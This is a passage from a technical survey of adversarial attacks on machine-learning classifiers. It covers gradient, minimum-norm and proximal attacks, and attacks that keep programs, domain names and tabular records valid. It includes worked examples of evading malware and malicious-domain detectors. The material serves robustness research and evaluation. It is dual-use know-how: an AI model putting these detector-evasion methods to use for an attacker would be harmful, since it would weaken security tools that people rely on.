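Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, applies the same idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ as well as ℓ2. The attack, FMN, looks for the most confident error within ε while moving ε towards the decision boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings, describes it as alternating between shrinking ε for as long as the input is adversarial and moving δ towards the wrong classes within the current ε. The budget ε starts at infinity, so the search is unrestricted at first. In Pintor's experiments, FMN found smaller perturbations than earlier ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks and did about as well as the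 best ℓ2 attacks.

An evaluator can also run an unmodified fixed-budget attack several times with different budgets. Cinà and colleagues double the budget ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one budget that fails and one that works, then bisect between them. They allow ten runs, which share 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network. With ε starting at 1, their setting for ℓ2, the attack on the running example succeeds at 1, fails at 0.5 and succeeds at 0.75. After ten runs, the smallest budget found to work is 0.6016.

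Bisection assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one. This holds for an exact solver, since a larger budget only adds candidates. A gradient solver can get stuck at a large ε despite succeeding at a smaller one, and the search then returns too high a value. Bisection still does well in practice, and some fixed-budget attacks converted this way rank among the strongest in AttackBench.

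### The question each version answers

A fixed-budget attack tests whether an attacker limited to ε can cause an error. This is the right test when the threat model states a limit, but it is less useful when nobody has a good reason for a particular ε. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attack can do well at one budget and badly at another.

A minimum-norm attack measures how far each input is from an error, and doesn't require choosing ε in advance. One run gives the success rate at every budget, because the evaluator can count the inputs whose smallest successful change is no larger than ε. Papers often report the median smallest change instead, which is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. The median and the success rate at a fixed budget can rank classifiers differently. Suppose three inputs need changes of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0 against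 one classifier, and 0.6 each against another. At a budget of 0.5, the first classifier makes one error and the second makes none, yet the first has the higher median, 0.9 compared with 0.6.

In most attacks, the penalty weight c doesn't correspond to anything about the attacker, and the evaluator varies it only to find the smallest change that succeeds. The exception is when the attacker pays for each alteration, as in the model by Li and colleagues, and the weight represents a price.

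With perfect solvers, the fixed-budget and minimum-norm versions would always give the same answer about whether a budget is enough. They would still return different inputs, which matters when the attacker has to work on a surrogate.

### Why confident errors transfer better

Let g in the running example be the attacker's surrogate, and let the real target be h(x) = 5x₁ − 2x₂ − 4, whose boundary is similar but not identical. The original input scores 4 on the target. The minimum-norm attack on g ends at (1.52, 1.36), where h is still 0.88, so the target still detects it. The attack with a budget of 1 ends at (1.2, 1.6), where h is −1.2, so it evades the target. Both attacks move in the same direction, along which the surrogate's boundary is 0.6 from the original input and the target's is 0.77, so a change that stops at the surrogate's boundary doesn't reach the target's.

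A confident error also withstands small changes to the input. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a slight further change may undo a Carlini–Wagner example made with m = 0.

Szegedy and colleagues had found that small perturbations that always fooled one digit network caused errors in 6.6% of cases on a network with larger hidden layers. Perturbations made for the larger network caused errors on the smaller one in 20.3% of cases. Larger random noise caused no errors on either network, so the perturbations did transfer, but not reliably.

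Raising the margin m in a Carlini–Wagner attack can produce more confident errors. In the running example, setting m = 2 moves the penalty attack on to a score of −2, with a change of 1, provided c is at least 0.4. Carlini and Wagner proposed testing defences with high-confidence examples computed on an undefended network, because they thought a good defence should stop such examples from transferring. Demontis and colleagues chose fixed-budget attacks for their study of transfer because these also produce confident errors, and they describe the advantage of such errors as widely accepted.

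Some of that advantage comes from perturbation size alone, since the more confident example has usually been altered more. In the running example, the minimum-norm attack would also have fooled the target if the attacker had scaled up its perturbation from 0.6 to 0.8. An evaluator therefore has to compare attacks at the same perturbation size to find out whether one transfers better than another.

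## How distance measures and solvers yield the known attacks

An evaluator needs a distance measure to compare attacks at the same size. For an attacker who follows the gradient, that measure also determines which features to change and by how much. The solver then turns one good step into a full search. Most well-known attacks combine one of a few distance measures with one of a few solvers.

### The best step in each norm

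Close to the original input, a smooth objective is almost linear:

A(x + δ) ≈ A(x) + ∇A(x)·δ

The attacker therefore wants the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that maximises the dot product ∇A·δ. Let aᵢ be the i-th entry of ∇A.

- Under ℓ∞, every feature may move by ε whatever the others do. The best step moves each one by the full ε in the direction of the sign of aᵢ, and A rises by ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).
- Under ℓ2, the dot product is largest when δ is parallel to the gradient. The best step is ε∇A/‖∇A‖₂, and A rises by ε‖∇A‖₂.
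- Under ℓ1, all features share one budget, and each unit spent on feature i raises A by |aᵢ|. The best step spends everything on the feature with the largest |aᵢ|, and A rises by ε times that value.

The gain is always ε times some norm of the gradient, and this second norm is the dual of the first. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, give a single formula for the best step:

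δᵢ = ε · sign(aᵢ) · (|aᵢ| / ‖∇A‖_q)^(q−1)

With p = 2, this is the normalised gradient. With p = ∞, the exponent is 0 and only the signs remain. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and every entry except the largest vanishes. Other values of p give steps between these cases. With p = 3, for example, the exponent is ½, so partial derivatives of size 4 and 3 give moves in the ratio 2 to 1.73.

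In the running example, the gradient of A = −g is (−4, 3). The table shows what a budget of 0.5 achieves.

| Norm | Step δ | Changed input | Drop in g | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.4, 0.3) | (1.6, 1.3) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.5, 0) | (1.5, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Only the ℓ∞ attack evades the classifier. Each of the three steps is optimal for its norm, so the results differ only because the limits allow different perturbations. With two features, the ℓ∞ limit allows a square around the original input, the ℓ2 limit a disc inside that square, and the ℓ1 limit a diamond inside the disc. The ℓ∞ attack ends at a corner of the square, where the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.71 and an ℓ1 length of 1.

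The gap widens with the number of features. If all d partial derivatives have the same size m, the three gains are εmd, εm√d and εm. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, these are in the ratio 784 to 28 to 1. If the score depends on a single pixel, the three gains are equal. No fixed factor therefore converts a budget in one norm into an equivalent budget in another. A classifier that withstands an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 but fails under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 need not be especially weak against ℓ∞ attacks, because the ℓ∞ budget allows much larger changes to the input.

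Under the other norms, as under ℓ2, the size of the smallest successful change to a linear classifier's input is the score divided by the dual norm of the gradient. In the example, this is 0.6 under ℓ2, 3/7 ≈ 0.43 under ℓ∞ and 3/4 = 0.75 under ℓ1.

Bounds on the features matter most under ℓ1. Suppose the attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 1, but x₁ can't go below 1.5. Lowering x₁ to 1.5 uses half the budget, and the best use of the rest is to raise x₂ to 1.5, which brings the score to −0.5. In an image with brightness between 0 and 1, no pixel can change by more than 1, so using all of an ℓ1 budget of 10 means changing at least ten pixels. A solver that ignores the bounds puts the whole budget on one pixel, and clipping then removes at least nine tenths of the change.

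Under ℓ0, the linear problem has no solution without bounds on the features, because an attacker who can change x₁ by any amount can lower g indefinitely. With bounds, the attacker calculates how much moving each feature to its better bound would lower g, then changes the features that would lower it most.

### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* made the ℓ∞ step a standalone attack, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM uses the training loss as its objective and needs only one gradient. For logistic regression, the step maximises the loss exactly, because the loss always increases as the linear score moves towards the wrong class. A logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25.

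For a neural network, the step is only an approximation, but it is often good enough. At the same budget, a network that made few errors on clean digits misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples, and its average confidence in the wrong labels was 97.6%. The paper's explanation is that networks are close to linear. In a linear model with n features and an average weight of size m, shifting every feature by ε in the worst direction changes the score by εmn. Each shift may be too small to notice, but the total grows with n, while random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

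The ℓ2 step has also been used as a one-step attack, which the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as "Fast Gradient L2". The survey also cites a result that shows the limits of a single step. FGSM caused errors on 63% to 69% of ImageNet photographs for all budgets from 2 to 32. If the network were linear over that range, a budget sixteen times as large should have caused many more errors.

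*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so a straight line through the input space crosses a series of regions, and the network is exactly linear within each. The original images and their FGSM examples lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction crossed significantly more regions than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result does rule out exact linearity, but the number of regions shows only how often the gradient changes, not by how much. The network can still be nearly linear along a line that crosses many regions, and that is enough for FGSM, which only needs the gradient to stay roughly right over a distance of ε.

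### Many small steps

If the gradient changes as the input moves, the attacker can take short steps and recompute it after each one. The iterative version of FGSM, called I-FGSM or BIM, takes T sign steps of size ε/T. These steps change each feature by at most ε in total, so the attack doesn't need to project onto the ℓ∞ limit. But a feature changes by the full ε only if every step moves it in the same direction.

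The attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) removes this restriction. It is a form of projected gradient ascent that starts at a random point within the budget and takes steps of any chosen size. The projection depends on the norm. Suppose the current perturbation is (−0.8, 0.6) and the budget is 0.5.

- Under ℓ∞, clip each entry separately, which gives (−0.5, 0.5).
- Under ℓ2, scale the whole perturbation down to length 0.5, which gives (−0.4, 0.3).
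- Under ℓ1, reduce the size of every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the sizes add up to 0.5. This gives (−0.35, 0.15).

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that clipping to both the ℓ∞ limit and the pixel bounds is still an exact projection, because both limit each feature separately. Under ℓ2, scaling down the perturbation and then clipping gives an allowed input, but not always the nearest one.

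*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used PGD in a training method. The developer looks for the weights that minimise the loss on the worst allowed perturbation of each training example, so every training step includes an attack. The paper justifies this with Danskin's theorem. The theorem implies that if the loss is continuously differentiable, its gradient with respect to the weights, taken at the worst perturbation, gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. PGD may not find the worst perturbation of a network's input, so the theorem supports the method without guaranteeing that it works.

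Using earlier gradients can also improve the steps. MI-FGSM keeps a running total m. At each step it multiplies m by a factor μ, adds the current gradient divided by its ℓ1 norm, and moves the input along the sign of the result. Suppose that μ = 1 and the first two normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.4) and (−0.5, 0.5). Plain sign steps would move the first feature up and then back down. The running total after the second gradient is (0.1, 0.9), so MI-FGSM moves both features up again. NI-FGSM is a variant that computes the gradient at a point further along m instead of at the current input. These attacks are popular for transfer, where the steadier direction seems to help.

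Momentum doesn't remove the need to choose a step size. Suppose the objective for a single feature peaks at a change of 0.3, and each sign step has size 0.2. Starting from 0, the attack moves to 0.2, then to 0.4, and then keeps alternating between the two. With a smaller step, the attack would end closer to the peak but take longer to get there.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which uses momentum and adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with large steps. At set points in the iteration budget, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far if too few recent steps have raised the objective or the best value has stopped improving. In the paper's experiments, PGD with a fixed step size soon stopped improving, with or without momentum, while APGD continued to raise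 the loss and ended with lower robust accuracy.

### What recent work proves about step sizes

The sign function discards the size of each partial derivative. Since sign(aᵢ) = aᵢ/|aᵢ|, a sign step of size α is a gradient step in which each feature has its own step size, α/|aᵢ|. Near a peak, the derivatives approach zero and these step sizes grow very large, although convergence theory usually requires them to shrink. Tao, Long and colleagues use the same identity to show that PGD is a projected gradient method whose step sizes depend only on the current gradient. They also cite simple convex problems on which sign steps never converge.

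The sign step is common in attacks and has been treated as an empirical device. The dual-norm derivation gives a good reason to use it, since the sign is the best direction for a step whose size is measured in ℓ∞. But the derivation does not determine how long each step should be, and choosing that length is the difficult part.

They fix this by dividing by an average over past steps, which is steadier than the current derivative alone. Averaging the squares of past gradients turns PGD into AdaGrad, a standard optimiser. Their own attack, AdaMI, averages the squares of past momentum values instead.

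Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, go further and never let the step size for a feature increase. At each iteration, they compute 1/|mᵢ| from the momentum mᵢ and keep the previous value if it is smaller. They multiply the momentum by this value and by a general step size that falls as 1/√t at iteration t. They were responding to a failure of I-FGSM, whose success rate fell from 37.1% after two iterations to 15.5% after twenty when examples computed on one ImageNet network were tested on another.

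Poor convergence may be only part of the explanation. The attack was maximising the surrogate's loss, but the failure occurred on the target network. If the perturbation becomes too specific to the surrogate, success on the target can fall even while the surrogate's loss is still rising. AttackBench provides separate evidence on white-box attacks. Cinà and colleagues found that no first-place attack used a fixed step size, and that nearly all the leading attacks normalised the gradient or used a linear projection, so the gradient's size did not determine the step size. These attacks also differ in other ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of step size.

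The convergence proofs in both papers cover only convex problems, which for an attack that maximises the loss means that the loss must be concave. Under that assumption, the 2026 paper proves that the gap to the highest possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of iterations. The proof applies to the average of all the points the attack visits, but the algorithm returns the last one.

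The loss of a neural network isn't generally concave in its input. The 2026 paper calls concavity a mild assumption because a successful adversarial example has a higher loss than the original and lies close to it. Neither fact implies concavity, since a convex function can also rise over a short distance. The case for decaying steps on real networks therefore rests on experiments.

Even with a perfect step size, an attack can fail if its objective scores the wrong inputs higher, as cross-entropy sometimes does. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image. The network correctly classified the version with the higher cross-entropy (1.196) but misclassified the other (1.057).

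Their attack keeps PGD's sign steps and clipping but changes the objective in stages. It first lowers the probability of the true class, then concentrates on raising the highest wrong probability. The difference between these two probabilities is positive exactly when the difference between the corresponding logits is, so the overall aim is the same as in older attacks, but the sequence of stages is new.

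### Stepping to the boundary

DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, uses the same linear approximation to estimate the smallest change that would fool a neural network. At each step, it approximates the network at the current input, applies the formula for the smallest change that fools a linear classifier, and changes the input by the result. It repeats this until the label changes.

With a single feature, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Suppose the score after a change of size s is 3 − 5s + s². At s = 0, the slope is −5, so the first step goes to 0.6, where the score is still 0.36. The slope there is −3.8, so the second step goes to 0.695, and the third goes to 0.697, which is correct to three decimal places. If the score were linear, the first step would reach zero exactly.

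With more features, DeepFool can end up farther from the original input than necessary, because each step is the shortest from the current point to the estimated boundary, and a series of such steps needn't lead to the boundary point nearest the original. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) addresses this with an attack called FAB, which handles ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. At each iteration, FAB estimates the boundary as DeepFool does, but projects both the current point and the original input onto it. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, moved slightly past the estimated boundary. Once FAB has a misclassified input, it moves part of the way back towards the original and searches again from there. Croce and Hein report that FAB matches or beats established attacks.

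### Mixed norms and proximal steps

EAD (elastic-net attack on deep neural networks) is a penalty attack that measures the size of a perturbation as its squared ℓ2 norm plus β times its ℓ1 norm. The ℓ1 term tends to reduce the number of features changed. EAD uses a Carlini–Wagner-style loss, and with β = 0 it reduces to the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack.

In the running example, the minimum-norm version of this problem is to minimise β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² while bringing the score to zero.

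| β | Perturbation | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.48, 0.36) | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 1 | (−0.54, 0.28) | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 4.5 or more | (−0.75, 0) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

As β increases, the attack relies more on the first feature, which has the larger weight, until it no longer changes the second at all. Ordinary gradient descent seldom sets an entry of the perturbation to exactly zero, because the ℓ1 norm is not differentiable there. EAD therefore takes a gradient step on the smooth terms, then shrinks every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, setting to zero any entry that would change sign.

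This shrinking is a proximal step, which takes a proposed perturbation v and finds the δ that minimises ‖δ‖ + (ρ/2)‖δ − v‖₂², so that δ is small but stays close to v. A larger ρ keeps δ closer to v. The table shows the result for each measure with v = (0.9, −0.4, 0.1) and ρ = 8, using the squared length for ℓ2.

| Measure | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, squared | Multiply every entry by ρ/(ρ + 2) | (0.72, −0.32, 0.08) |
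| ℓ1 | Shrink every entry towards zero by 1/ρ | (0.775, −0.275, 0) |
| ℓ0 | Set an entry to zero if its square is below 2/ρ | (0.9, 0, 0) |
| ℓ∞ | Cap the largest entries at a common level | (0.775, −0.4, 0.1) |

Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) adjusts the penalty weight during a single run, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack starts a new run for each weight it tries. PDPGD alternates between two updates. The first changes the perturbation to lower the penalised sum, taking a gradient step on the loss and a proximal step on the norm. The second raises the weight on the loss while the input is still classified correctly and lowers it once the attack succeeds.

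The ℓ0 distance, which counts the changed features, stays constant under almost any small change to the perturbation, so its gradient is useless. σ-zero replaces the count with the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), where σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09 of a feature, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, and a change of 1 as 0.999. The attack can use this sum's gradient to minimise it together with the loss. After each step, σ-zero also sets changes below a threshold to exactly zero. It raises the threshold while the input is misclassified and lowers it otherwise.

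### Splitting the problem in two

In a minimum-norm attack, the norm is simple and the classifier is complicated. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two by using two copies of the changed input. The copy x′ has to stay close to the original, the copy z has to receive the label the attacker wants, and the two must end up equal. A vector s keeps track of their disagreement. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general method for problems of this kind, repeats three updates:

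1. Choose x′ to be close to the original input and also close to z − s. This is a proximal step.
2. Choose z to lower the classifier's loss while staying close to x′ + s.
3. Add x′ − z to s, so that any remaining disagreement carries more weight in the next round.

Only the first update depends on the norm, and it has an exact formula for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. For ℓ∞, Zhao and colleagues solve it numerically with Adam, although sorting the entries by size is enough to find the magnitude at which to clip them. The second update uses the clipped logit loss, tanh substitution and Adam optimiser from the Carlini–Wagner attack. ADMM therefore makes only the norm easier to handle and still relies on an approximate search through the network.

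Zhao and colleagues describe their attacks as the strongest so far in every norm. For attacks targeting randomly chosen wrong labels on handwritten digits, the mean ℓ2 change was 1.87, compared with 2.00 for Carlini–Wagner, and the mean ℓ1 change was 10.6, compared with 12.5 for EAD. The mean number of changed pixels fell from 17.5 to 15.7.

Some of the other comparisons are less convincing. On ImageNet, with the hardest wrong label as the target for each image, the ADMM attack's reported mean ℓ2 change is 19% below Carlini–Wagner's. But the ADMM attack succeeded in 97% of these cases and Carlini–Wagner in all of them. The means include only successes, and leaving out a few difficult images can lower a mean considerably. For ℓ∞, the ADMM attack was compared only with one-step and ten-step gradient attacks, while each ADMM run used up to 100 rounds with 2,000 optimiser steps per round on the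 network.

### Two attempts at a common framework

Balda et al. and Zhao et al. both presented a unified way to generate adversarial examples, but they unify different things. Balda et al. derive existing attacks from the linear approximation. Minimising the linearised score within a norm limit gives FGSM when the objective is the training loss and the norm is ℓ∞. Minimising the norm until the linearised score reaches zero gives one step of DeepFool. Both are convex problems with exact solutions.

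Balda and colleagues kept FGSM's ℓ∞ limit but replaced its training loss with the gap between the probability of the true class and that of its closest competitor. The new one-step attack fooled networks more often than FGSM on digits and small colour photographs. They also proposed measuring robustness by dividing the score gap by the dual norm of its gradient and averaging the results. This measure ranked four networks in the same order as the sizes of DeepFool's perturbations did. It is exact only for a linear classifier, and for a network it can be too high or too low.

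The same approach extends to models that output several numbers instead of a label, where the attacker tries to change the output vector as much as possible. Under ℓ1, the best linearised attack still changes a single feature, and under ℓ2 it follows the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the derivatives. Under ℓ∞, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. The sign step of FGSM therefore depends on having a single score to maximise.

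The framework mainly leaves out the search after the first step. That step can be repeated from each new point, but solving each linear problem exactly doesn't guarantee a good solution to the original problem. Extra convex constraints, such as bounds on the pixels, fit into the framework but not into its closed formula. The ℓ0 count doesn't fit into the framework because it isn't convex.

The ADMM framework covers ℓ0 as well as the other three measures and the bounds, and it works on the network itself instead of a linear approximation. But it handles only minimum-norm attacks with a chosen wrong label, and it replaces the earlier attacks with one new algorithm instead of deriving FGSM, PGD or DeepFool as special cases. Neither framework therefore accounts for all the known attacks, which differ in both the optimisation problem and the method used to solve it.

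The table describes the usual versions, since software libraries often change the loss or add norms.

| Attack | Objective | Norm | Treatment of size | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Cross-entropy | ℓ∞ | Fixed budget | One sign step |
| I-FGSM (BIM) | Cross-entropy | ℓ∞ | Fixed budget | T sign steps of size ε/T |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Fixed budget | Gradient steps with projection from a random start |
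| MI-FGSM | Cross-entropy | ℓ∞ | Fixed budget | Sign steps with momentum |
| APGD | Cross-entropy or difference of logits ratio | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Fixed budget | PGD with momentum and adaptive steps |
| L-BFGS | Cross-entropy for a chosen label | ℓ2 | Penalty, with a search over its weight | L-BFGS with bounds |
| Carlini–Wagner | Clipped logit difference | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Penalty; ℓ0 and ℓ∞ also need an outer loop | Adam |
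| EAD | Clipped logit difference | ℓ1 mixed with ℓ2 | Penalty, with a search over its weight | Gradient and proximal steps |
| DeepFool | Linearised gap to the nearest class | ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Minimum norm | Repeated steps to the estimated boundary |
| FAB | Linearised gap to the nearest class | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Minimum norm | As DeepFool, with a pull towards the original |
| DDN | Cross-entropy | ℓ2 | Minimum norm, by adjusting ε | Normalised gradient steps |
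| FMN | Logit difference | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Minimum norm, by adjusting ε | Normalised gradient steps with projection |
| ADMM | Clipped logit difference for a chosen label | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | Minimum norm, by splitting | Proximal steps and Adam in turn |
| PDPGD | Misclassification loss | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ∞ | Minimum norm, with an adaptive weight | Gradient and proximal steps |
| σ-zero | Clipped logit difference | ℓ0 | Minimum norm, with a smooth count | Normalised gradient steps and a threshold |

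## Allowed changes that a distance cannot describe

Most of these attacks let the attacker turn x into any point that is close enough to it and within the bounds on each feature. That suits photographs, because a photograph with slightly different pixels is still a photograph. But a program with one wrong byte may not run, and a loan application is invalid if its monthly instalment is even slightly inconsistent with the amount, the interest rate and the term.

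In the running example, the change the attacker needs depends on the rules about the input, even though the classifier stays the same. The attacker reaches the boundary with an ℓ2 change of 0.6, or 1 if features can only increase. If x₂ must also be a whole number, the attacker has to raise it from 1 to 3, a change of 2, to get the score below 0.

A norm ball makes the attacker too strong in these cases, but it can also make the attacker too weak. A spammer can add a thousand harmless words to a message almost as easily as ten, but a small budget ε rules out the longer addition. No value of ε corrects both errors, because an ε large enough to allow the thousand words also lets the attacker delete the whole advertisement.

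### Manipulations instead of added vectors

*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of malware detection, generalises the attack problem to cover manipulations specific to an application. The changed input becomes x′ = h(x, δ) instead of x + δ. The manipulation function h always returns a valid input, and δ holds its settings, so δ need no longer be the difference between two vectors. The common problem is then

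δ* ∈ argmax A(h(x, δ), y, κ), over all permitted δ

and Φ(x) is the set of inputs that h can produce from x. Choosing h(x, δ) = x + δ and limiting ‖δ‖ gives back the norm ball. If features can only increase, the evaluator can choose h(x, δ) = x + max(0, δ), feature by feature. The solver can then try any δ without ever producing a forbidden decrease.

### Real objects and feature vectors

The rules usually concern the real object, while the gradient concerns its features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, separate the two. The problem space contains the objects themselves, such as programs or emails, and the feature space contains the vectors that the classifier receives. A function E extracts the features, so an object z has the feature vector x = E(z). (Papers usually write φ for this function, which is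 easy to confuse with Φ.)

An attacker who has found a good feature vector still needs an object that has those features. Finding one is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. Several objects may share one vector, as "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same word counts. Other vectors belong to no object, such as one that counts three links in an email but five links to the same site. The problem hardly arises for images, where the features are the pixels. If the feature map E is differentiable but not invertible, the attacker can carry the gradient back through it to the object. For software, E is typically neither invertible nor differentiable.

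Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, put the manipulation inside the objective, so that the attacker maximises A(E(h(z, δ))). Their gradient-based method for malware detectors works in both spaces by turns:

1. Apply h to the object with the current settings δ.
2. Extract the features of the result.
3. Follow the gradient in feature space to a better vector.
4. Find the settings whose object has features closest to that vector, and repeat.

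They illustrate the last step with a detector that represents each byte value as a point in the plane, with value 0 at (1, 2) and value 1 at (1, 5). The gradient step moves a byte from (1, 2) to (1, 4.5), which doesn't correspond to any byte value. The nearest value is at (1, 5), so the attacker changes the byte from 0 to 1. If the gradient step had moved it only to (1, 3), the nearest value would still have been 0, and the byte would not have changed. Even when the byte does change, its new value can be less favourable to the attacker than the point the gradient step reached, so the method repeats.

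*URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which presents a toolkit for testing classifiers on many kinds of input, illustrates how this detour can make an attack slower and less successful. One target was a neural network that distinguishes domain names generated by malware from ordinary ones, using 20 numerical features of each name. The attacker could edit up to three characters. A search that scored each edited name by the classifier's loss succeeded for 85% of 2,000 names. In a second test, the attack ran PGD on the features first, then searched for edits that changed the features in the same direction as PGD had. Success fell to 56%, and the average time per name rose from 0.4 to 23 seconds. Eykholt and colleagues think that some of PGD's target vectors corresponded to no possible name.

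Impossible vectors also make poor training data. After ordinary training, the same network classified 19% of adversarial names and 92% of unaltered names correctly. Training on PGD's feature vectors raised its accuracy on adversarial names to 29% but cut its accuracy on unaltered names to 82%. Training on adversarial names raised accuracy on adversarial names to 45% and left accuracy on unaltered names at 92%. The same toolkit produced these training names and the test attacks, which probably helped, but that doesn't explain why training on feature vectors reduced accuracy on unaltered names so much.

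### What a real change brings with it

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that an evaluator should specify for any attack on real objects:

- which transformations are available to the attacker
- what the changed object must still do or mean
- whether it has to look plausible to a person
- which automatic clean-up steps, such as image compression or the removal of unused code, it has to survive

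Meeting these conditions can alter features that the attacker did not want to change, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose the running example classifies web domains. Let x₁ be the number of connections to a domain, in thousands, and x₂ the average number per computer. Two computers use the domain, so every real record has x₂ = x₁/2, as the starting point (2, 1) does. The attacker wants to raise x₂ by 0.5, which on its own would lower the score by 1.5. But this takes a thousand more connections, which raises x₁ by 1 and adds 4 to the score. Overall, the score rises by 2.5, which leaves the attacker worse off.

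Two theorems relate attacks in the two spaces. The first is that an attack on the real object can exist only if a successful attack exists in feature space under the feature constraints. An evaluator can therefore look for the feature-space attack first, which is easier, and stop if none exists. This works only if the constraints allow every change that a real object can undergo. If a small norm ball is used instead, the feature-space attack may fail even though a real one exists.

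The second theorem shows that a real attack exists if a feature-space attack exists and the attacker can produce each permitted feature change with some valid transformation. Images nearly meet the requirement on transformations because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but software generally doesn't meet it. The side effects also prevent any attack on a real object from being more confident than the most confident attack in feature space.

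### Repairing dependent features at every step

Many datasets are tables of records, where the rules are explicit formulas. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) observes that most attacks on them are adapted from image attacks. These attacks differ in how many kinds of rule they can handle.

The simplest adaptation is to run an ordinary attack and correct the record afterwards. In the web-domain example, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.4 who ignores the rule reaches (0.88, 1.84), with a score of −4. But 880 connections from two computers make an average of 440, not 1,840. Correcting x₂ to 0.44 raises the score to 0.2, so the classifier flags the record. A consistent adversarial example does exist within the same budget, at (0.76, 0.38), with a score of −0.1. The ordinary attack missed it because it raised the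 average, whereas a consistent attack has to lower both features.

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) makes the correction part of every step. It groups dependent features into families and chooses a representative for each, such as the number of connections. At each iteration, the attack finds the modifiable feature with the largest gradient. If the feature belongs to a family, the attack moves the representative along its own gradient and recalculates the others from it. If the new record is too far from the original, the attack halves the step until the record is within the budget. If the feature is independent, the attack moves it along its gradient and projects the result. FENCE has update rules for ranges, ratios, averages, fixed sums and categories encoded as a single 1 among zeros.

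In the example, FENCE succeeds by lowering x₁ and recalculating x₂, but it would fail if the weight on x₂ were −10 instead of −3. FENCE would still remove connections because it would follow the gradient for x₁ alone, but the lower average would then raise the score by more than the lower total reduced it. Using the derivative of the score along the whole family, with x₂ replaced by x₁/2, would avoid this.

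Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on a neural network that classifies web domains from a company's traffic logs. The network used 89 features, of which the attacker could change 31. Starting from 412 malicious domains that the network had detected, the fixed-budget version of FENCE succeeded for 98.3% at an ℓ2 distance of 20, and the penalty version for 79%. An unmodified Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded for about 98%, but its records were inconsistent. In one of them, a single computer made 233.56 connections at an average of 59.94 per computer. When Chernikova and Oprea corrected the Carlini–Wagner records afterwards, only 2 of the 412 still evaded the network. (The paper prints this as 0.005%, but it is about 0.5%.)

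That comparison puts later correction at a slight disadvantage. The Carlini–Wagner loss they describe has no margin, so almost any correction can push the record back over the boundary. Another of their baselines changed randomly chosen features but kept them consistent, and it had a 91.7% success rate. At this distance, handling the dependencies between features properly mattered far more than choosing the best feature.

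Consistent features can still be unrealistic. The corrected version of the record with 233.56 connections still has that fractional count. In one of FENCE's examples, the domain's registration age rises from 349 to 3,616, presumably in days. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge that an attacker would have to register the domain and wait, and suggest keeping that feature fixed if the wait is too long.

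### Penalties for broken rules

An evaluator can add the rules to the objective instead of writing an update procedure for each family. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) translate each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and positive when it doesn't.

| Rule | Penalty |
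|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a = b | Absolute value of a − b |
| a is one of several listed values | Distance from a to the nearest listed value |
| Both of two rules | Sum of their penalties |
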